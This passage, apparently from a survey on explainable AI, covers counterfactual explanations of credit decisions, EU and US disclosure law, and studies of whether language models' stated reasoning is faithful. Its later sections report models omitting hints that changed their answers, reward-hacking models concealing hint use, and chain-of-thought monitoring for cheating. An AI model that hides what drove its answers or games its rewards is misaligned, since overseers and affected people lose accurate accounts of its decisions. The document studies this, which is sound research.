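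The same caution applies in medicine. Wachter and colleagues also trained a network to score women's risk of diabetes. The explanation for one woman was that an insulin reading of 154.3 would have given her a score of 0.51. She can't choose her insulin level, and a treatment that changed it might not change her actual risk.

Companies cite this kind of manipulation as a reason for keeping their models secret. Huang and Grote add that privileged people can adjust their applications more easily, so detailed explanations could widen inequalities.

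### Challenging one decision

Someone who asks for recourse accepts the decision and tries to meet the lender's standard, while someone who contests the decision thinks the lender made a mistake. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, not prove that the decision was wrong.

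They contrast this with justifying the model as a whole, which they leave to developers and institutions. A person who contests a single decision has to find the error, often against an institution that would prefer to keep it hidden.

A lender can be justified in using a model even if a particular decision is open to challenge. If the model is right about 95 per cent of applicants, its record is a good reason to use it, and a refused applicant has to argue that they are probably among the other 5 per cent. Likewise, a model may perform equally well for every ethnic group and still treat one applicant worse because of their race. It seems right to separate the question of whether to use the model from the question of whether a decision was correct, but in practice the second depends on the first, since a reviewer will want to know how often the model errs before overturning a decision.

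Discrimination is the clearest ground for a challenge. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whom employers turned down for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. A useful counterfactual for Behm is that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still need to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered the result and that it did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant could receive the same explanation and have no such reports.

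"You would have got an interview if you had been white" needs less support, but the applicant has to receive it first. A white man might also have got the interview when a white woman or a black man would not. To rule out discrimination, someone would have to check every combination of changes to the forbidden characteristics. With two values each, three characteristics give seven combinations and ten give 1,023.

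A company that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can pick a harmless one, such as that another year of experience would have changed the decision. Huang and Grote argue that the applicant should be able to rely on any counterfactual that reveals a forbidden reason, even if a smaller change would also have altered the decision. They are surely right, because the company also chooses how to measure the size of a change.

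A model can also use a sensible pattern that doesn't fit the person. In one of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan will suffer chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. But this patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause a build-up of too much iron in the body. The explanation "You would have been at low risk if you were not vegan" gives him a good argument against the prediction, but only if he knows enough medicine to recognise it.

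Counterfactuals are an indirect way to find errors in the data. Suppose the missed payment on the loan applicant's record belongs to a stranger with the same name. Telling the applicant that $4,000 more income or another year in the job would have changed the decision would not reveal this. The lender could find the mistake more easily by showing the applicant the record and asking whether it is correct.

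Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. The limit protects trade secrets and other people's data. With the loan formula, for example, an applicant who knew their own score could work out all three weights from three more scores. Huang and Grote leave open how much an institution should have to spend on case workers. They also assume that the decision is fully automated. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the applicant also needs to know how the officer used the score.

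### What the law makes lenders disclose

Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to give counterfactuals for all automated decisions, favourable or not, even when the law did not require it. The main EU and US laws that apply to a refused borrower require less. None of the provisions below requires the lender to show the applicant why the decision was right, though some legal scholars want such a requirement. The provisions differ in what the lender must disclose about how it decided and in what the applicant can do next.

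| Law | How the lender decided | What the applicant can do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 (EU) | The procedure and principles it actually applied | Obtain human intervention, give their view, contest the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | The logic of the automated assessment and its effect on the decision | Give their view, request a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nothing further under this article |
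| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | The principal reasons for the refusal | Nothing further under the rules on reasons |
| Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado) | The role the system played | Correct factual errors, request human review |

### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision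 if a lender draws strongly on the score.

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, since the word appears only in recital 71, an introductory passage without legal force. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

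An expert for that court thought that the agency should disclose its formula, the value it gave the customer on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice instead required a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far a change in the customer's personal data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

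The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. A believable list of reasons from a separate program would not comply if those reasons had played no part in the score. The person must also be able to understand which of their data the company used, so a lender that mentioned only time in the job would probably have disclosed too little. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not make a general rule excluding trade secrets from the right of access.

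The Court reasoned mainly that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It did not require the agency to show the customer that its scores predicted who would pay.

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers lenders specifically, and member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, borrowers can request human intervention when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. They can then get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The processing need not be fully automated, so the directive should also help an applicant whose loan officer made the final decision after seeing an automated score.

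*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes the right to an explanation as implicit in the GDPR and explicit in Article 86 of the AI Act. Article 86 covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so it may add little for borrowers.

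Its start date is less certain. Prajescu and Confalonieri gave 2 August 2027. The Act as published in 2024 set a general start date of 2 August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so the date may have changed since they wrote. Those rules cover risk management and representative training data, which are relevant to whether using a model is justified, but they do not require a lender to give that justification to a refused applicant.

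### The United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the lender's qualifying score is not specific enough.

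The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose its reasons for a refusal. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. The SHAP scores for the loan came from two similar comparisons, one of which put income first and the other missed payments. If the applicant used in the second comparison is typical of those who only just pass, the lender could lawfully put either reason first.

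The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of employment" as a reason without adding that a fourth year would have been enough. The rules therefore require the lender to explain part of how it decided, but not to provide a counterfactual.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued guidance that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use algorithms too complex for them to understand. It warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of those explanations. In 2023 it added that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on its sample form if it was not the real reason. The bureau withdrew both documents in May 2025, along with dozens of others. The statute and the regulation still require specific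 reasons, but lenders now have less official guidance on how to identify the reasons for a neural network's decision.

Colorado's new law concentrates on what happens after a refusal. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a business whose automated system materially influences an adverse decision to send the person, within 30 days, a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role. The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of the personal data it used. A lender can use its federal notice to meet the notice requirement if it also contains what Colorado requires. The business may withhold trade secrets but must tell the person it has done so.

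The law replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. It is due to start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the company x.AI could delay it. The state was still consulting on draft rules in late October 2026. Writing on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that businesses would see the final rules only shortly before they had to comply. Crenshaw also pointed out that the attorney general's office had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but that the promise is not binding.

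California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they give people access to more detail about how a system processed their information, including its parameters and output. The rules apply only to larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data, and only where the system substantially replaces human judgement. A lender whose officers properly review each score could fall outside California's rules and still have to comply with Colorado's.

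In Colorado, an applicant whose file wrongly includes a stranger's missed payment could have it corrected, which would raise the score from 1.8 to 2.6. If the record is accurate, the applicant cannot demand to have the score corrected, because the law excludes predictions and scores from the right to correction. But they can request a review by a trained person with the authority to reverse the decision, where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, have access to the main factors behind the score, and not simply defer to the score. Of all these provisions, the right to a review comes closest to requiring someone to ask whether the refusal was right.

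## Language models that state their own reasons

A large language model has no readable list of goals either, but anyone can ask it why it gave an answer and get a fluent reply. It is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each one based on the text so far, including the tokens it has already written. A language model can produce both a decision and the reasons for it, whereas a separate network produced the Frogger agent's reasons.

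### Reasons before and after the answer

Suppose a lender gives a language model the refused applicant's file and asks it to reason step by step before deciding. The model might write that the applicant has missed a payment and has been in the job for only three years, then "refuse". Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought. Reasoning models routinely write one because their developers train them to reason at length before answering. If the lender instead asks only for a verdict and then asks for the reasons, the model may write the same sentences after "refuse".

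Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the first procedure as two steps:

c ~ M(· | x)

ŷ ~ M(· | x, c)

The model M generates the reasoning c from the question x, and then generates the answer ŷ from the question and the reasoning together. Deleting the sentence about the missed payment could therefore change the verdict. In the second procedure, the answer comes from x alone, and the model generates the explanation e afterwards:

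ŷ ~ M(· | x)

e ~ M(· | x, ŷ)

Nothing in e can have affected ŷ, because the lender already had the verdict.

A chain of thought can help cause an answer, but the answer may also depend on the question alone, because the question is still part of the input when the model answers. An explanation written after the answer can't have caused it, but may still describe the cause correctly, since the model could draw on internal activity stored from earlier in the conversation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) cites work in which models could sometimes report a concept that researchers had inserted into this activity. But a model can learn to write plausible explanations without learning to report on its internal activity.

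### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it said it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

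Inside the model, the researchers had found two calculations running in parallel:

- **An approximate path** combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and gave a total near 92.
- **An exact path** combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and gave a total ending in 5.

The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. Neither path carries a 1. The researchers found the same two paths when they analysed the conversation in which the model described carrying.

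The schoolbook account justifies the answer well, since anyone can follow it and see that 95 is right, but it appears to be false as an explanation of how the model got the answer. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through adjustments to its weights, and training did not require its explanations to match its method.

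An explanation that a model gives after its answer can also be correct. In another test, researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances" and then explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Parts of the network that respond to preeclampsia had been active before the model named the condition. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. The diagnosis in the model's explanation had therefore helped produce its answer.

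### How the researchers traced the calculation

It is hard to read such a calculation off the network directly because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used a "replacement model", which a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes in more detail. They proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the original's neurons using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas.
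2. They labelled features by looking at what activated them. For addition, they ran every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, 10,000 in all, and plotted when each feature was active.
3. For a single prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They call the result an attribution graph.
4. They removed the weakest contributions and grouped similar features together.

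LIME and SHAP score a model's inputs, whereas an attribution graph also scores the steps between the inputs and the answer. But the graph describes a replacement model, which may work differently from the original model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions by altering the original.

Their simplest test used the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The graph had an intermediate step for Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model wrote "Sacramento".

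The researchers tested the exact path for addition on a list of academic references. One reference gave volume 36 of a journal, and the model had to predict the year. If the journal published one volume a year starting in 1960, the answer is 36 + 1959 = 1995. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active, although the text contained no sum. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

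This is stronger evidence than the model's own account, because the researchers could predict what would happen when they interfered. It is still incomplete, because they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. In building the replacement model, they also took as given how the original moves information between words. The tests show that the model uses the last-digit feature, but they are weaker evidence that it does no carrying anywhere else.

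### Whether models mention a hint

Tracing how a model computes even one sum takes a lot of work, so most researchers test faithfulness without examining the model's internals. They add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 on a wide range of academic subjects and 198 on graduate-level science. It then answered each question again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted it as influenced, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The results for the five hints that consisted of text were:

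| What the hint told the model | Answers that switched | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag listed this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

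Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it.

Reasoning that left out the hint would usually have given some other argument for the answer. Since the hints all pointed to wrong answers, that argument could hardly be a good justification either. This makes the omission more harmful than the model's account in the arithmetic case, which was a false explanation but supported the right answer.

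The percentages depend heavily on the counting method. Young also searched the reasoning for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models. This second method gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent, and a rate of 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9 for the professor's opinion. A likely reason is that the phrase search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's view. A model could mention the professor, say it will work the problem out independently, and then argue badly for the professor's answer.

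Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong option to first place, and 186 of 5,976 answers (about 3 per cent) switched to it. If as many answers switched by chance with each of the other hints, nearly three in ten of the 650 cases in the first row had nothing to do with the hint, so the models had no influence to acknowledge. The low figure for earlier answers would then understate how often models acknowledge a hint that changed their answer, though the other rows would be affected much less.

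Asking the model directly doesn't solve the problem. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the researchers then asked models whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced their reasoning. The question suggests there was something to notice, so a "yes" is weak evidence that the model has reported a real cause of its answer.

People who see only the final answer learn even less. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 such cases and found that 55.4 per cent mentioned the hint in the reasoning but not in the answer, while 11.8 per cent mentioned it in neither. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, because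 a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. But an applicant who receives only the final answer would still not learn what had changed the decision.

### Earlier tests on models and people

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 reasoning tasks with a bias built into the prompt. In one version, the prompt began with worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. When the bias favoured a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models' reasoning almost never mentioned the bias.

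Psychologists had found something very similar in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking passers-by in a shop to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often can't observe the causes of their choices and instead report causes that are commonly considered plausible. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this description, since a person who had added 36 and 59 would probably have said the same.

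Replacing a language model with a loan officer would not guarantee a faithful explanation, but that is no reason to trust the models' explanations more. The model does have one practical advantage: researchers can run it thousands of times on the same file with one detail changed.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. According to Young, who took the six kinds of hint from this work, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of honesty. Chen and colleagues also found that models rewarded in training for exploiting a hint used the hints more, but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. One would expect this if training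 rewards the answer and ignores whether the reasoning is honest.

Young tested DeepSeek-R1 again and got 74.8 per cent instead of 39. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the company hosting the model may have updated it. Because of these differences, the two figures don't show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

Written reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions in which a model took a plainly illogical step without acknowledging it. To test whether the models could recognise such steps, the researchers had them grade their own solutions in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 solutions with a confirmed error of this kind, and the paper interprets this as a sign that the strongest models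 are aware of their errors. But the model also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions, so the result is much weaker evidence of awareness than it appears.

### Incomplete reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava object that reasoning may be incomplete, rather than unfaithful, when it omits a hint. A network's calculation is spread over a huge number of operations, and any readable summary has to leave out most of them. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. They then applied other tests to the same reasoning.

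One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many of the settings tested, and in 60 per cent for one model with one type of hint. The study also separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning, and found that the reasoning could carry part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

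Similarly, a loan officer might dislike an applicant and therefore list only the weaknesses in the file, then read the list and refuse the loan. The list contributed to the refusal, so it is part of the explanation, but it leaves out the dislike, which the applicant would most want to know about and could use to contest the decision. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning is sound, but an incomplete explanation can mislead someone just as badly as an unfaithful one.

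Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each question 128 times to see whether the hint would turn up in some of the reasoning. If n of the samples switched to the hinted answer and c of those mentioned the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among k of them is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor's opinion as the hint, this reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for Google's gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. With a data tag as the hint, extra samples made little difference.

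They take the rise as a sign that much of the reasoning was only incomplete. However, the figure can be high even if individual samples rarely mention the hint. If each sample had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples would be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89 per cent. An engineer who can draw 16 samples may therefore learn about the hint, but an applicant who gets one explanation would have only a 13 per cent chance of seeing it mentioned.

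### Problems that need written steps

The hint experiments may also make written reasoning look less useful than it is for harder work. A model can follow a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but a network can carry out only a limited number of steps before it produces the next token. If a long calculation needs more steps than that, the model has to write intermediate results and read them back. Those results help determine the answer, and a reader can check them.

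A model's stated reasoning doesn't need to describe the whole calculation to help people detect dangerous behaviour. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that the text only needs to correlate with the behaviour one wants to catch. For example, a plan to cheat on a long programming task might appear in the reasoning even if many other influences did not.

This defence applies only while the model needs to write the steps down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

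### Translating internal activity into text

If the written reasoning leaves out more of the calculation, researchers have to look inside the network to find it. Lindsey's update, published on 3 December 2026, reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic's team has therefore shifted from trying to understand networks fully to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

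Cammarata is more optimistic about full understanding. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together was misread, and that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, researchers who knew what each neuron responds to would still have to work out how millions of neurons combine to produce a particular refusal.

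Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the translation method, which uses two modified copies of the language model. The first copy receives the internal activity at one point in a text, a long list of numbers h, and writes a description z. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training minimises the average squared error,

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. A description that lets the second copy recover more of the activity earns the first copy a higher reward.

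The researchers scored the reconstruction on a scale from 0, no better than always guessing the average activity, to 1, a perfect reconstruction. Before this training, they taught both copies with ordinary summaries of the text, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. After it, the scores were 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions conveyed much more about the activity than the summaries did but still left out a substantial part.

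The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activity at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had started the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, turned both versions back into numbers, and shifted the model's activity by the difference. With a strong enough shift, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the second line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the change worked only about half the time.

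The descriptions can also be false. They sometimes include details that aren't in the text, such as a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Training requires only that a description be useful for reconstruction, not that it be true or even readable.

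The method partly reproduces the original problem, because a language model is again writing a plausible account of what a network did. But this account has to pass a test that depends on the network's activity, unlike Claude's claim that it carried the 1. That makes the translations more trustworthy than self-explanations. Lindsey's team already bases monitors for models in public use on such tools, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

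For now, these descriptions work best as leads to follow up. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. They could confirm the lead because they had the training data, which a person refused a loan by a language model would not have.

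## Experiments on whether explanations make people accept the right AI advice

Few people who receive an explanation can check it against a model's training data or internal activity. A doctor or loan officer usually sees the case, the advice and perhaps some reasons, and must decide whether to follow the advice. Ye and Johnson measured only whether explanations raised auditors' belief in an expert system's conclusions. Researchers working with learned models have since run dozens of experiments that include some wrong advice, to count how often people accept it.

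### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Researchers usually measure trust, an attitude, by asking people how much they trust a system, and reliance, a behaviour, by counting how often people follow its advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that neither measure shows whether people follow the right advice. People may have to use a system they distrust, or may make few mistakes simply by accepting everything an accurate system recommends. They found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Explanations and other interventions improved it in seven of those studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

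Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications with a program that gives the right advice on 70 of them. The table shows invented results for an officer who gets no explanation, an explanation that only persuades, or an explanation that exposes the program's mistakes.

| | No explanation | Explanation that only persuades | Explanation that exposes mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 56 | 63 | 63 |
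| Right advice overridden | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong advice followed | 18 | 21 | 11 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 12 | 9 | 19 |
| Reliance (all advice followed) | 74 | 84 | 74 |
| Accuracy (right decisions) | 68 | 72 | 82 |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong advice followed) | 60% | 70% | 37% |

The persuasive explanation raises the number of correct decisions by four because the program is right more often than it is wrong, although the officer also accepts more of its mistakes. The explanation that exposes mistakes raises the number of correct decisions by 14 but leaves reliance at 74, so measuring only reliance would miss this improvement.

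Trust is even less closely related to accuracy. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies, most of which measured trust with questionnaires. The average correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it was 0.196, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use in their analysis. Differences in explainability were associated with only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust (0.196 squared). The results also varied between studies far more than chance would produce.

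A correlation can't show that explanations cause trust, since people who already trust a system may rate it as easier to understand. A stronger correlation isn't necessarily better either, because an explanation that exposes a bad model should lower trust, as it did when students learned that the wolf classifier was detecting snow.

People may also misjudge whether an explanation has influenced them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. For some patients they saw doses suggested by an AI system, and for others they also saw an explanation showing which inputs had mattered most. The suggestions significantly influenced the doses, but the explanations added no further influence. Doctors' reports of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with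 whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Language models can write explanations more fluently than older explanation programs, and in any tone. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such explanations help people decide. They gave 320 people advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the participants read a table of facts about an American adult and judged whether that person earned more than $108,000 a year. The other half judged from similar facts whether a secondary-school student had passed a course.

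Within each half, one group saw only the model's prediction. The other three also saw an explanation, which was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers got the extreme version by asking GPT-4o for a style of propaganda and logical fallacies. One case was a 28-year-old manager who worked 28 hours a week and had made large capital gains. In the neutral explanation, GPT-4o wrote that managers usually earn well and that bonuses could make up for short hours. In the extreme one, it described her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

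In every version, GPT-4o gave its answer before its reasons and based both on the same table that participants could see. The explanations offered participants GPT-4o's interpretation of the facts but no new facts about the person.

Each participant judged 20 cases after six practice cases. For each case, they rated their confidence in their decision and then learned the right answer. Across the full set of cases, GPT-4o was right on about 72 to 76 per cent of the income cases and 67 to 69 per cent of the student cases.

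The four groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.44). If the explanations had no effect, differences at least this large would occur 44 per cent of the time. They did differ in reliance (p = 0.03). People followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and the increase for mildly persuasive explanations was just short of significance. Reliance declined with extreme persuasion, possibly because people found the propaganda unconvincing. Subtler persuasion could still be a problem, since the extreme version was easy to recognise.

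Marusich and colleagues then analysed right and wrong advice separately. Every group followed right advice more often than wrong advice, so people were using some judgement. But when people saw explanations, their reliance on wrong advice rose as much as their reliance on right advice, and in some groups more. This analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance.

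The explanations may have changed people's decisions even though the experiment found no significant difference in accuracy. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time, and an explanation makes people follow both right and wrong advice five percentage points more often. Out of 100 decisions, people get 3.5 more right by following right advice and 1.5 more wrong by following wrong advice, for a net gain of two correct decisions. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a gain. The gain disappears if reliance on wrong advice rises a little more than twice as much as reliance on right advice.

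The persuasive explanations may also have made people less likely to outperform the model. About 30 per cent of people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the model, as were 31 per cent of those given neutral explanations, compared with 22.5 per cent for mild persuasion and 23.8 per cent for extreme persuasion. These differences were not statistically significant. People also took much longer to decide after reading the extreme explanations, and none of the explanations made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy.

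GPT-4o was out of date when the experiment ended. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found that the styles differed in much the same way as they had with GPT-4o. That makes the result more relevant to newer models, but they did not test the newer explanations on people.

The pattern had appeared before language models wrote the explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that explanations had improved joint decisions only in studies where the AI alone did better than both the person and the best team. People in such a study would do best by always following the AI, so an explanation could look helpful just by making them follow it more often. Bansal and colleagues instead used three tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. People with the AI's help did better than either alone,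 but explanations did not increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Wrong AI advice can mislead professionals too. In an experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, clinicians diagnosed patients from written case descriptions with an AI model's help. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 per cent over their unaided accuracy when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations. It fell by 11.3 per cent when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions, and explanations did not make up for the loss.

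The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted a biased model's use of irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The students who examined the wolf classifier had noticed a similar fault, but their task was to judge the classifier itself. A clinician diagnosing one patient has less reason to look for a pattern in the model's mistakes.

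### How much explanations add to accuracy

Results vary so much between experiments that an average over many is more informative. The largest recent meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covers 27 articles on tasks in which people choose from a fixed set of answers. It compares people who received explained advice with people who received no advice (4,589 participants) and with people who received unexplained advice (7,706 participants).

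Because the experiments used different tasks, Haag converted each result to a standardised difference:

difference = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people in the experiment differed from one another. Haag also applied a small correction for experiments with few participants.

| Comparison | Standardised difference | p |
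|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | < 0.001 |
| Explained against unexplained advice | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Same, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | < 0.01 |
| Same, without the high-risk studies | 0.07 | 0.06 |

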